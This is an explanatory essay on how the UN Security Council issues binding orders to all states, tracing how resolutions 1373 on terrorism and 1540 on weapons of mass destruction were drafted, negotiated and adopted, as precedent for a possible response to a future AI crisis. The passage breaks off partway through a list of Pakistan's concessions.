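# How crises have produced fast Security Council resolutions, and what an AI crisis might produce

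## What can the Security Council order states to do?

The United Nations Security Council is the fifteen-member body that UN member states have made responsible for keeping international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are its permanent members (the P5). The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Most international bodies can only make recommendations, but the Council can also give orders that all 193 member states have agreed in advance to carry out.

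The Council usually directs its orders at a particular war or government, but it has responded to a few crises with resolutions addressed to every state. The best-known are resolution 1373 on terrorism (2001), resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction (2004) and resolution 2177 on Ebola (2014). These are the closest precedents for what the Council might do after a serious AI incident. The basic law and procedure behind them are fairly simple, though lawyers and governments still disagree about the finer points.

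### Nine votes and no veto

Article 27 of the Charter of the United Nations, the treaty that founded the organisation, sets the voting rule. Each of the Council's fifteen members has one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine votes. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any of the five permanent members can veto a draft by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it.

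Read literally, the phrase would require all five permanent members to vote "yes", but in practice an abstention does not block a resolution. South Africa challenged a 1970 resolution because two permanent members had abstained. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), because the Council had long adopted resolutions despite such abstentions and the UN's members had accepted this. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to be seen blocking it can therefore abstain.

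The voting arithmetic favours the five permanent members, because a draft they all vote for needs only four votes from the ten elected members. Seven elected members can block a draft by withholding support, which leaves it short of the required nine votes, but they have to coordinate. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. This duty does not apply under Chapter VII, which covers threats to the peace, so a permanent member can veto coercive measures in a crisis it caused.

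### Where the power to give orders comes from

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". No parliament has to ratify a decision before it takes effect internationally. The International Court of Justice has said that the duty extends to Council members that voted against the decision and to states with no seat on the Council. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty.

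Chapter VII describes the strongest uses of this power. It opens with Article 39, under which the Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter contains no definition of a threat to the peace, so this threat determination is largely a political judgement by whoever sits on the Council that year. Once the Council has made it, several things become possible:

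- Under Article 40 it can call on the parties to comply with provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, to stop matters getting worse.
- Under Article 41 it can decide on measures short of armed force. The article mentions cutting economic relations, transport, communications and diplomatic ties.
- Under Article 42 it can authorise force, if it considers that the Article 41 measures would be, or have proved, inadequate.

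Article 41 lists measures that the Council's action "may include", which leaves room for measures not listed in 1945. In 1993, for example, the Council used Chapter VII to create a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a type of institution the Charter does not mention.

States have long disagreed about whether the Council can bind them without acting under Chapter VII. The Court held in 1971 that it can, because Article 25 refers to "decisions" in general and is not part of Chapter VII. France and the United Kingdom told the Council they disagreed. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, sides with the Court and points out that the United Kingdom had itself argued for the broad reading in a 1949 case. A July 2006 resolution on North Korea's missiles seems to support the study's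 view. The Council left Chapter VII out of the text because China did not want it there, but still used the verbs "demands" and "requires", and the British and Japanese representatives described the resolution as binding.

In practice, governments that want a resolution to be clearly binding include a determination that a threat to the peace exists, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII", and the verb "decides" in the relevant paragraphs. References to the chapter became much more common after the Cold War. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2013) found that 10 of 37 resolutions (27 percent) were adopted under Chapter VII in 1990, and that 32 of 53 (60 percent) at least referred to it in 2012.

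### "Decides" and "calls upon"

Even when a resolution mentions Chapter VII, parts of it may not be binding. The preamble gives reasons and background, and the numbered operative paragraphs that follow can differ in legal force. The opening verb of each operative paragraph usually indicates whether it is binding.

The Council gives an order in resolution 827, which created the Yugoslavia tribunal, when it "decides" that "all States shall cooperate fully with the International Tribunal". Resolution 1803 (2008) tightened sanctions on Iran under Chapter VII, but in some paragraphs the Council only "calls upon" states to act, for example to "inspect the cargoes to and from Iran". Security Council Report classes those paragraphs as non-mandatory. A state could ignore them without breaking the law, although some jurists hold that a state must at least consider a Council recommendation in good faith.

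"Urges" and "invites" are plainly weaker than "decides", but the force of "calls upon" is less clear. In its 1971 opinion, the International Court of Justice treated a paragraph beginning "Calls upon all States" as binding. To decide whether a resolution binds, the Court looked at its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions invoked and the surrounding circumstances. The circumstances in that case were unusual because the Council had already recalled members' obligations under Article 25 in an earlier resolution on the same subject. It is therefore safer to presume that "calls upon" does not bind unless something else in the text or the record indicates otherwise.

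No court routinely settles these questions, and the Council is the only authoritative interpreter of its own resolutions, so permanent members can let a resolution pass and still disagree about what it means. In March 2024 the United States abstained on a Gaza ceasefire resolution, allowing it to pass, then insisted that it was non-binding. Russia and China rejected that reading, as JNS's *Russia, China reject Washington’s view that UN resolution is ‘non-binding’* (2024) reported.

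### Press statements, presidential statements and resolutions

The Council has weaker ways of speaking than a resolution, and after a shock it often uses one of them first.

The press statement is the weakest of the Council's texts. All fifteen members must agree on the words, and the Council's president, an office that rotates monthly, then reads them to journalists. The published version carries the notice "not an official record". Members negotiate these statements in informal consultations, which are not legally meetings of the Council, so a press statement is not a Council decision and binds nobody. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2012) found that members use press statements when time is short or when they cannot agree on anything more formal. Later resolutions can still draw on a press statement. In March 2000, some members opposed a planned presidential statement on women,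 peace and security, so it was issued as a press statement instead. Later that year, the Council referred to it in resolution 1325 and repeated one of its recommendations.

The next type of action is the presidential statement, which the president reads out at a formal meeting and the UN publishes as a Council document. The Council usually adopts these by consensus too, according to the United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council*. An elected member, which cannot veto a resolution, can therefore in principle hold up a statement by refusing consensus. It can also object without blocking the statement. *Dissociation by Venezuela from a presidential statement on Syria* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) describes a statement that the Council adopted that August although Venezuela had distanced itself from it.

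Security Council Report looked for a presidential statement that members clearly meant to be binding and found none. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard handbook on Council procedure, argue that such a statement can still be legally binding. In *Understanding Notes by the President as “decisions” of the Security Council* (2019), they note that the Charter never uses the word "resolution", only "decisions", and argue that a decision's legal force depends on its content rather than its format. In *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language* (2016), they list seven statements in which the Council "demands" something, including one telling the armed group Boko Haram to cease hostilities and disarm.

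Sievers and Daws make a good point about the Charter's text, but their examples give it weaker support than they could. All seven make demands on the parties to particular conflicts, several repeat duties those parties already had, and none places a new duty on states in general. Sievers and Daws also accept that the Council puts most of its mandatory provisions in resolutions, because governments believe that resolutions carry more weight. A resolution is therefore the realistic choice for an order to all states. It ranks highest of the three forms and is the only one the Council votes on.

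### Orders about one country and orders for everyone

Sanctions already place duties on all states. In 1977 the Council imposed an arms embargo on South Africa, which required every state to stop selling it weapons. The Council's 1993 arms and petroleum embargo on UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, also bound every state. But each measure concerned only one country or conflict, so a government with no dealings there had little to do.

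A legislative resolution is not limited to one particular situation. *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions* quotes the international lawyer Stefan Talmon, for whom the hallmark of international legislation is the "general and abstract character of the obligations imposed". A particular event may trigger the duties, but they apply to an indefinite number of future cases and usually have no end date. Such a resolution is like a statute that defines what counts as a debt for everybody from now on, rather than a court order that requires one person to pay a debt.

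By this standard, the Council's practice changed in 2001, when resolution 1373 imposed general counter-terrorism duties on every state immediately, whether or not it had any connection with the September 11 attacks. States normally make such rules by treaty, which each government can negotiate, sign or decline. In the 1990s the Council had run territories, drawn borders, set up tribunals and ruled on compensation. This was already far more than its founders had pictured, but Marschik (2005) argues that all of these activities still served to restore peace in a specific place. Some lawyers, including Wang (2025) in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, deny that the Council has the power to impose general duties on all states.

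It is not always clear which resolutions count as legislative. Hou (2022), in *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*, complains that scholars apply the label by gut feeling and that nobody has set out exactly what makes a resolution legislative. That seems a little unfair to Talmon, but some cases are mixed. The duty to cooperate with the Yugoslavia tribunal applied to all states and had no fixed end, but it arose from wars in one region. It is probably best to treat generality as a matter of degree, judged by how much a resolution requires of states uninvolved in the original crisis.

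Both sorts of order are limited by whom the Council can bind. The Charter places duties on states, and Security Council Report found no consensus on whether the Council can directly bind armed groups, individuals or other private actors. The Council usually reaches them indirectly, by ordering governments to freeze an account or prohibit a sale under their own law. A Council order would therefore most likely reach an AI company as a national statute or regulation.

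### How a text is made, and what a crisis can shorten

A sponsor, often called the penholder, writes the first draft of a resolution. For many subjects, this is France, the United Kingdom or the United States. The sponsor usually discusses the draft with the other permanent members first, since any of them could veto it. The elected members tend to see it later, after the main compromises have been made. The public meeting and the vote come last. This order is customary, and no law requires it. Informal consultations leave no official record, so outsiders mostly have to reconstruct the negotiations from leaked drafts and diplomats' recollections.

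This sequence does not always hold. In April 1968 five elected members, Algeria, Ethiopia, India, Pakistan and Senegal, proposed a draft on the white-minority regime in Southern Rhodesia that could have allowed a broader use of force. The United Kingdom proposed a narrower text six days later. According to Security Council Report, the compromise kept most of the British substance and the five states' opening words, "acting under Chapter VII", which is how the phrase entered Council resolutions. Many drafts get no such compromise. UN News' *Journey of a Security Council resolution* (2024) reports that after the Gaza war began in October 2023, the Council adopted several resolutions, while other drafts were vetoed or failed to get nine votes.

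Almost every stage before the vote can be shortened in an emergency. A sponsor can save days by copying language from existing treaties and older resolutions. The elected members' reading time is probably the easiest to cut, because none of them has a veto and the sponsor needs only a few of their votes. The meeting can be very short, since the Charter sets no minimum period for debate. It can also start without waiting for delegations to arrive, because Article 28 requires every Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. Urgency may push the permanent members towards agreement, but procedural shortcuts can't get a resolution past one that objects firmly enough to vote "no".

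Security Council Report observes that political compromise, and sometimes the urgency of a situation, often take priority over careful drafting. A resolution adopted quickly may contain an unclear verb or an undefined term, and every state then has to work out what it must do.

A fast resolution may therefore be weak, or binding but vague. Comparing crises requires looking at the number of days from the shock to the vote, the legal force of the text, and what the text obliges states to do.

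## How did resolution 1373 pass seventeen days after the 11 September attacks?

On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaida, an Islamist militant network based in Afghanistan, hijacked four passenger aircraft. They crashed two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon near Washington, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. The Security Council adopted resolution 1368 the next day, condemning the attacks and asking states to cooperate. On 28 September it adopted resolution 1373, which ordered every state to change its laws and practices.

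### Resolution 1368, the day after

The Council met at noon on 12 September and began with a minute of silence, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4370th meeting* (2001). Jean-David Levitte, the French ambassador and that month's president, limited the speakers' list to the fifteen members, partly because the General Assembly was due to discuss the attacks at 3 p.m. After the statements, he asked members to vote by standing instead of raising their hands. All fifteen stood, and the meeting closed at 12.45 p.m.

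Resolution 1368 called on states to help bring the attackers to justice and to carry out existing terrorism treaties and Council resolutions, but it created no new duties. It also reaffirmed the right of self-defence. Nicholas Rostow, who was General Counsel of the United States mission to the UN at about this time, points out in *Before and After* (2002) that the reaffirmation implied the attacks had triggered this right, although the Council knew almost nothing yet about who was behind them.

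In resolution 1368, the Council treated the attacks, "like any act of international terrorism", as a threat to international peace and security. Because this finding covered a whole category of conduct and was not tied to a particular country, the Council only had to reaffirm it when it imposed general duties on states two weeks later.

Several members already wanted to go further. Mauritius suggested a special Council summit, and Ukraine suggested a meeting of ministers, perhaps in the week of 24 September. Levitte said that the world needed a global strategy. But no speaker that day proposed new legal duties for all states.

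### From the American draft to the vote

The United States had had no permanent ambassador at the UN since January. The Senate had spent months on John Negroponte's nomination, mainly because of his record as ambassador to Honduras in the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Out of the Frying Pan, Into His Diplomatic Element* (2001) reports that the Senate's foreign relations committee approved him two days after the attacks, that the full Senate soon followed, and that on 19 September he was in New York, presenting his credentials and urging the Council to pass sweeping measures.

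Eight of the seventeen days had passed before Negroponte, the US ambassador, took up his post. He later said that the resolution got through "in record time, in four or five days", which would mean negotiations began around 23 or 24 September. PBS NewsHour's *United Nations Calls on World to Crack Down on Terrorism* (2001) reports that the United States proposed the text on Wednesday 26 September, two days before the vote. The accounts could both be right if the United States followed the usual practice of going to the other permanent members first. The elected members probably had about two days to read the text and get instructions from their capitals.

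The Council negotiated in private, and its formal papers don't name the draft's sponsor. They describe the draft only as a text "prepared in the course of the Council's prior consultations". Aita (2001) reported that the United States wrote it, in *UN Security Council Enacts New Measures Against Terrorism*, an article for the US State Department's news service.

The public part was extremely short. The record of the UN Security Council's *4385th meeting* (2001) has Levitte opening the meeting at 9.55 p.m. on Friday 28 September. He asked whether anyone objected to an immediate vote, counted fifteen raised hands and closed the meeting at 10 p.m. No member explained its vote, before or after. (A press release, the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), puts the meeting at 10.50 to 10.53 p.m., but it carries a notice that it is not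 an official record.)

The General Assembly was due to begin its own debate on terrorism the following Monday, with more than 140 countries expected to speak, but the Council had already decided what they all had to do. According to PBS NewsHour, some governments objected that the full Assembly of 189 states should have considered such a text. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, replied that there was "now, today, a very real threat". That is a good argument for acting quickly against al-Qaida, but a weaker one for imposing permanent duties on every state. Those duties could have waited a week for the Assembly's views, though the sponsor might have lost some support by delaying.

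### What the resolution ordered

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* has nine operative paragraphs. The Council invoked Chapter VII just before the first. Almost all the binding duties are in paragraphs 1 and 2, which open with "decides that all States shall".

Paragraph 1 is about money. Every state must:

- prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts;
- make it a crime to provide or collect funds wilfully for such acts;
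- freeze without delay the assets of people who commit, attempt or facilitate them, along with those of companies and agents acting for these people;
- forbid anyone on its territory to make money or financial services available to them.

Paragraph 2 bars states from supporting terrorists in other ways, actively or passively, and requires them to suppress recruitment and cut off the supply of weapons. They must deny safe haven to those who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts, bring offenders to justice, and punish terrorism as a serious crime in their own law. They must also give each other "the greatest measure of assistance" in criminal investigations, and use effective border controls and checks on identity papers to stop terrorists from moving around.

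In paragraph 3 the Council only "calls upon" states. It asks them to speed up the exchange of operational information, to join the existing terrorism treaties, and to check that asylum seekers have not taken part in terrorism. It also asks them not to refuse to extradite alleged terrorists because of claims of political motivation. Paragraphs 4 and 5 contain observations and declarations, including that terrorism is contrary to the purposes and principles of the United Nations.

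The resolution's binding and non-binding paragraphs overlap somewhat. Paragraph 2 obliges states to warn each other of terrorist acts "by exchange of information", while paragraph 3 only asks them to exchange more of it. Some press reports also confused obligations with requests. PBS NewsHour said that states "must" intensify the exchange of operational information, which the Council had only called for, and the Los Angeles Times described the whole resolution as "a call" for action. A government that relied on the press in 2001 could have overestimated or underestimated its obligations.

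Many of the binding duties require a result and leave the method to each state. A government has to "prevent" terrorist financing, but it can choose its own bank rules and police powers. It also has to decide what counts as a terrorist act, because the Council did not define the term. None of these duties has an end date.

### The committee and the 90-day deadline

Paragraph 6 set up a committee of all fifteen Council members, soon known as the Counter-Terrorism Committee, to monitor how states implemented the resolution. Greenstock became its chair. The Council gave the committee 30 days to produce a work programme, which is dated 19 October, nine days before the deadline. States had 90 days, until 27 December 2001, to report on what they had done.

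The Council "decides" to establish the committee, but in the same sentence it uses the softer phrase "calls upon" to ask states to report to it. Greenstock (2002) still treated the reports as compulsory. In *Countering Terrorism*, a talk at the Carnegie Council in February 2002, he said that the committee was "requiring" a report from every member state and would keep badgering those that had not sent one.

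Two months after the deadline, 137 of 189 states had reported. Greenstock called this the best response any UN resolution had ever had, and said that the UN normally considers half the membership a good result. Rostow writes that almost all members had reported by the end of the first year. The quality of the reports varied a lot. One country sent 58 single-spaced pages with appendices, and others sent brief outlines.

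Rostow describes how the committee handled the states' reports. It split into three subcommittees, each of which aimed to get through five reports a week with help from outside experts in fields such as finance, customs and policing. If a state wrote that money laundering was illegal and therefore did not take place, the experts asked how it enforced the law and checked for violations. The subcommittee drafted a letter with further questions, the full committee approved it, and the state was expected to reply, but the committee issued no final certificate. Some states had no idea how to write or apply the necessary laws, so the committee also tried to match them with governments that could help.

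The resolution set no specific penalty for states that did not comply. Greenstock said that states had an obligation under Chapter VII but that "we cannot compel them", so the committee would have to persuade them. He held open briefings for the whole UN membership at least every fortnight, partly so that states outside the Council would accept a text they had not negotiated. The high number of reports shows that governments took the request seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of how many froze assets or prosecuted anyone.

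### Where the wording came from

Negroponte called the resolution "unprecedented", but according to Aita he also said that it drew heavily on texts the UN had already approved. Both descriptions are fair, because the Council took familiar wording and made it binding on all states for the first time.

The resolution drew mainly on the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which the General Assembly had adopted in December 1999. Its financing offence closely follows the convention's. In both, a person commits the crime by wilfully providing or collecting funds, "by any means, directly or indirectly", intending them to be used for terrorism or knowing that they will be.

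By September 2001 only four states had ratified the convention: Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan. It needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, which it did in April 2002, so it bound no state at the time of the vote. Four of the five permanent members voted to make the core of the convention binding on all states without having ratified it themselves. The United States, which drafted the resolution, ratified the convention nine months later, in June 2002.

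The Council also changed the terms it borrowed from the convention. The convention defines the crime as financing either offences listed in earlier treaties, such as hijacking and hostage-taking, or violence meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. A state that has not joined one of the listed treaties may exclude that treaty. The resolution refers only to the financing of "terrorist acts", and it neither lists offences nor lets states exclude any. It is therefore broader than the convention in some respects, and states can't withdraw from it.

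Other parts of the convention remained voluntary, since paragraph 3 of the resolution only calls upon states to join it. A government could therefore decline to join the convention and still be bound by its central prohibition.

The sanctions on Afghanistan were a second model. In resolution 1267 of October 1999, the Council ordered all states to freeze the assets of the Taliban, the movement that ruled most of the country and sheltered al-Qaida's leader, Osama bin Laden. The Council also set up a committee of all its members to run the sanctions. Resolution 1373 has a similar freeze and committee, but it leaves each government to identify the targets, whereas the Afghan committee chose whose funds states had to freeze. A third source was a 1970 General Assembly declaration, which the preamble cites for the principle that states must not assist terrorism in other states or tolerate its organisation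 on their own territory.

Borrowing this language must have saved time. Diplomats and legal advisers had argued over much of it for years, so a foreign ministry could approve it in two days far more easily than a new text. But the borrowing doesn't explain why the permanent members were willing to make the language binding, since the convention had been open to all five for almost two years and only one had ratified it.

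### Why the permanent members agreed

No government explained its vote on 28 September, so the best evidence of the five governments' motives is what they said and did before and after the vote.

The American motive is the easiest to establish. Aita quotes Negroponte as saying that the resolution mattered for "enlisting the operational cooperation" of all other member states. The United States could use military force in Afghanistan, but it needed other governments to close bank accounts in dozens of friendly countries. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Priority at the U.N* attributes to President George W. Bush the underlying idea that terrorism cannot function without money. Greenstock explained why the duties had to cover every state. If governments suppress terrorism in 80 percent of the world, he said, terrorists can move to the remaining 20 percent, or even the last 1 percent. A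 treaty would have left that gap open for as long as any state stayed out.

For the United Kingdom and France, the resolution advanced a policy they already held and helped a close ally. The United Kingdom had little to lose, as it had already ratified the financing convention. At a Council meeting in November 2001, summarised in the United Nations' *Resolution 1377 (2001) Adopted Unanimously* (2001), its foreign secretary, Jack Straw, said that his country had lost over 3,000 people to terrorism in thirty years and that measures to carry out resolution 1373 were already before Parliament. France had supported a joint response from the first day. At the same meeting its foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, backed the American military response and said he wanted the financing convention to enter into force.

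Russia's and China's motives for supporting the resolution are harder to determine. A common explanation is that both saw uses for it at home, Russia against Chechen separatists and China against Uyghur groups in Xinjiang, but the evidence differs between the two countries.

Russia had wanted the Council to take up terrorism for two years before the attacks. In 1999 bombs destroyed apartment buildings in Moscow, and the government blamed Chechen terrorists. Rostow links the Council's sanctions on the Taliban that October, under Russia's presidency, to the bombings. The same month, on Russia's initiative, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1269, a general appeal for cooperation against terrorism. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, reminded the Council of that resolution on 12 September 2001 and read out a message in which President Vladimir Putin said that Russia "knows very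 well what terror is". Through the American draft, Russia got more than it had managed to get alone. But neither Lavrov's speech nor the UN summary of what Russia's foreign minister told the Council in November mentions Chechnya.

China's position in September was more general. Its ambassador, Wang Yingfan, said that the Council should play "a leading role" against terrorism, which suited a government with a veto there. At the November meeting, six weeks after the vote, the foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, said that "East Turkestan forces" had long received training and money from international terrorist groups and had killed innocent people in Xinjiang. He called them part of the international terrorist threat and warned against double standards. Paragraphs 1 and 2 of the resolution prohibit such support, so China was ready to apply the resolution to its own opponents. The speech is good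 evidence of how China meant to use the text by November, but it doesn't prove that the same aim decided its vote in September.

The diplomats most closely involved emphasised other causes. Rostow attributes the adoption to the "immediate pressure" of the attacks. Negroponte told the Los Angeles Times that because they had happened in New York they "touched all the delegations". Both men worked for the US government, which wrote the draft, and had reason to present the vote as solidarity rather than a bargain. However, the Los Angeles Times credits Negroponte with securing Russian and Chinese backing and mentions no concession in return. Russia and China would probably have voted yes anyway, since a veto would have meant siding against the victim of the attacks in its own city. The resolution's possible uses at home probably made the decision more comfortable.

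The resolution also constrained the permanent members very little. Each could apply its own definition of terrorism. The committee that examined the reports worked by consensus, which, as Rostow notes, gave every member a veto. Elected members lose that veto after two years, but a permanent member keeps it and could always block criticism of its own record.

Rostow writes in a footnote that a few weeks later the influence of the attacks might have faded too much for a similar resolution to pass. Resolution 1377, which ministers adopted unanimously on 12 November, is consistent with his view. It declared terrorism one of the most serious threats to peace in the new century, urged states to carry out resolution 1373 and offered help to those that could not, but it added no new binding duties. This is weak evidence for his view, because there is no sign that anyone had asked for such duties.

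## Why did resolution 1540 take seven months?

On 28 April 2004, thirty-one months after resolution 1373, the Security Council again imposed general duties on every state. Resolution 1540 is meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, smugglers and anyone else not acting for a government. The Council adopted it unanimously, 218 days after President Bush asked for such a resolution, whereas it had adopted resolution 1373 seventeen days after the September 11 attacks.

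The United States had asked for resolution 1540, and the permanent members had drafted much of it, before the revelations in February 2004 about Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear black market. Khan, a metallurgist, had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and then sold the technology abroad through a network of companies and middlemen. Many accounts still link the resolution to his exposure. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* says that the 2001 attacks and "the revelations in February 2004" motivated the Council, and the Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* gives much the same explanation.

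### Did the Khan network cause the resolution?

| Date | Event | Days after Bush's call |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2003 | Bush asks for a resolution in a speech to the General Assembly | 0 |
| Early October 2003 | German and Italian authorities stop the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya | about 10 |
| 19 December 2003 | Libya renounces its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | 87 |
| 4 February 2004 | Khan confesses on Pakistani television | 134 |
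| 24 March 2004 | The United States presents a draft to the whole Council | 183 |
| 22 April 2004 | The Council holds an open debate | 212 |
| 28 April 2004 | The Council votes 15-0 | 218 |

The *BBC China* was carrying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and investigators traced the parts through Khan's network to a factory in Malaysia. The Council adopted the resolution 84 days after Khan's confession, but more than half of the work came before the confession.

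In his September speech, Bush asked the Council to make states criminalise the proliferation of these weapons, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials on their territory. The final text includes all three. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan 2005), a detailed history of the drafting, reports that the permanent members had a first draft in October. By 16 December the draft had paragraphs on national laws and domestic controls. Three days later, on the day of Libya's announcement, a new version put both paragraphs under Chapter VII. The core of the resolution had therefore been drafted about seven weeks before Khan confessed.

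The exposure of Khan's network can't have started the process, which was already under way. But American and British intelligence agencies had been following the network for years, so it may have influenced Bush's request before the public knew about it. Al-Qaida's attempts to obtain such weapons were another reason to act. The United Kingdom had already suggested a Council committee on proliferation to its European partners in early 2003, and in May Bush had announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which a group of states cooperates to stop suspicious shipments.

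It did help the sponsors argue their case, because it was now hard to argue that private trafficking was only a theoretical danger. On 11 February 2004, a week after the confession, Bush described the network and the *BBC China* in a speech and urged the Council to pass his proposal quickly. In April the American and Russian representatives both warned the Council about black markets in these weapons. Indonesia thought the draft one-sided but agreed that "recent revelations" had demonstrated an urgent need to act.

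The exposure also put Pakistan in an awkward position. As an elected member of the Council, it had to negotiate a resolution on trafficking just after its most famous scientist had confessed to trafficking.

### What every state had to do

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* has twelve operative paragraphs. The first three set out the core duties:

- Under paragraph 1, states must give no support of any kind to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.
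- Under paragraph 2, states must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of these things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing.
- Under paragraph 3, states must set up domestic controls over the weapons and "related materials". They have to account for these items, protect them physically, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports and goods passing through on the way to another country.

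Paragraph 1 added the least, since resolution 1373 had already required states to cut off the supply of weapons to terrorists. Paragraph 3 was the most demanding. A country that had never wanted nuclear, chemical or biological weapons might still have a factory able to make centrifuge parts, or a port through which they could pass. It now needed officials who could recognise the parts, check who would end up using them, and penalise an exporter who broke the rules. The Philippine ambassador told the Council that his country had nothing to proliferate but would have the same obligations as countries that did.

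The Council defined three terms in a footnote, "for the purpose of this resolution only". "Means of delivery" are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which excludes ordinary trucks and piloted aircraft. A "non-State actor" is an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". "Related materials" are materials, equipment and technology that could be used for these weapons and are either covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or listed on national control lists.

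The definition of a non-state actor depends on whether somebody has a government's authority, not on their motives, so the Council could avoid arguing over who is a terrorist. But Datan doubts whether the provision could have been used against Khan's network, because the network was closely tied to the Pakistani state and the lines of authority were deliberately blurred. The export controls in paragraph 3 would be easier to apply to a case like Khan's, because a state has to control what leaves its territory, whoever is selling it.

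The definition of related materials is less helpful because it relies partly on each government's own list. In paragraph 6 the Council "calls upon" states to develop such lists when necessary, but it supplied none. The Council also did not define "appropriate effective" laws and measures, although the phrase or a variant appears throughout the core duties. Morocco has since suggested a similar approach for AI.

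### Six months among the permanent members

Accounts differ on when the other four permanent members joined the drafting. Datan says October, while the Arms Control Association dates the talks from December. Arms Control Today, the association's journal, reports that the United States spent nearly three months writing its proposal and another three persuading the other four. An early draft may have circulated in October, with little serious bargaining until December. Datan finds that the text was changing rapidly that month. American, Russian and combined versions circulated, and a new draft sometimes appeared every three or four days. One US official said that "at one point or another, everybody had objected to something".

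The whole Council received a draft only after 183 of the 218 days had passed. This left the elected members just over a month to consider a text that the permanent members had worked on for most of the winter. The elected members had some knowledge of it before then, because drafts had leaked to other governments, journalists and campaigners. Datan thinks the leaks were partly intentional.

Resolution 1373 took most of its duties from a finished convention on terrorist financing, but no equivalent treaty covered private access to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The General Assembly's legal committee was still negotiating a convention on nuclear terrorism, and agreed on a text only in April 2005, after seven years. No recent attack forced the Council to finish within days, either. Resolution 1540 therefore took longer than resolution 1373, but much less time than the nuclear terrorism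 convention.

#### China and the word "interdict"

The December drafts called upon states to cooperate to prevent, "and if necessary interdict", shipments that would contribute to proliferation. Interdicting a shipment means stopping it in transit, for example by boarding a ship and seizing the cargo. China doubted that this was legal. On the high seas, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. A Council text that mentioned interdiction might also have appeared to give the Proliferation Security Initiative UN approval.

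The drafts of December, January and February all mentioned interdiction, but the reference was gone by 24 March. The new paragraph called for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", consistent with international law. When reporters asked Negroponte, still the US ambassador, whether he had dropped interdiction to get China's agreement, he avoided the question. The Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004) contains his answers and the March draft. China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, told the Council in April that the reference was "deleted at the request of the Chinese delegation". According to Datan, China was the last permanent member to accept the text and did so only after the deletion.

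The exposure of the Khan network added pressure on the permanent members to agree on something, but it didn't make China accept a provision it opposed. The *BBC China* was a very strong example in favor of interdiction, and Bush used it to make that case in February. Six weeks later, his negotiators dropped the word "interdiction" from the draft. China had opposed the reference even though the disputed paragraph was non-binding and only "called upon" states to act.

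After the vote, the US representative, James Cunningham, still urged states to "stop, impede, intercept and otherwise prevent" trafficking, and invited them to join the initiative. Wang said that states had to comply strictly with international law and settle their differences through dialogue. The replacement wording was loose enough for both governments to vote for it while still disagreeing about intercepting ships.

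#### The assurance on existing treaties

Paragraph 5 provides that nothing in the resolution conflicts with or alters the rights and obligations of parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. It also leaves unchanged the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the bodies that carry out inspections under the nuclear and chemical treaties.

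This assurance was already in the March draft, so the permanent members had agreed on it before they presented the text to the rest of the Council. It suited them because the NPT recognises only those five as nuclear-weapon states. It also reassured other parties that the Council was not rewriting treaties they had negotiated. It did little for the countries that had stayed out of the NPT, including Pakistan and India, which feared that the Council would hold them to treaties they had refused to join. They had some reason to fear this, since the March draft's preamble referred to the importance "for all states to adopt and fully implement" such treaties.

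### What Pakistan objected to, and what it won

Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, objected to much of the draft in the open debate of 22 April, in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). He first said, without naming Khan, that Pakistan had recently "detected and dismantled" a proliferation network involving its own nationals and those of other countries.

Akram questioned whether the Council had any right to prescribe laws for member states. He said five states with nuclear weapons and vetoes were poorly placed to oversee other countries' disarmament. He argued that the danger from non-state actors might be real but wasn't imminent, so it did not justify using Chapter VII, which could later become a pretext for force. He also called the committee unnecessary and the definitions unclear, and complained that the sponsors were reluctant to put most of their public assurances into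 the draft.

Some of the objections were plainly self-interested. Pakistan had nuclear weapons outside the NPT and did not want foreigners asking for access to its facilities. But the legal objections were serious, and countries with no comparable secrets raised several of them too.

The sponsors revised the text three times. In a speech after the vote, in the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), Akram listed the changes that had allowed him to support it. They included:

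- the word "henceforth" in the preamble, which he took to mean that the resolution did not apply to past events;
- references to treaties that now concerned only the states that were parties to them;
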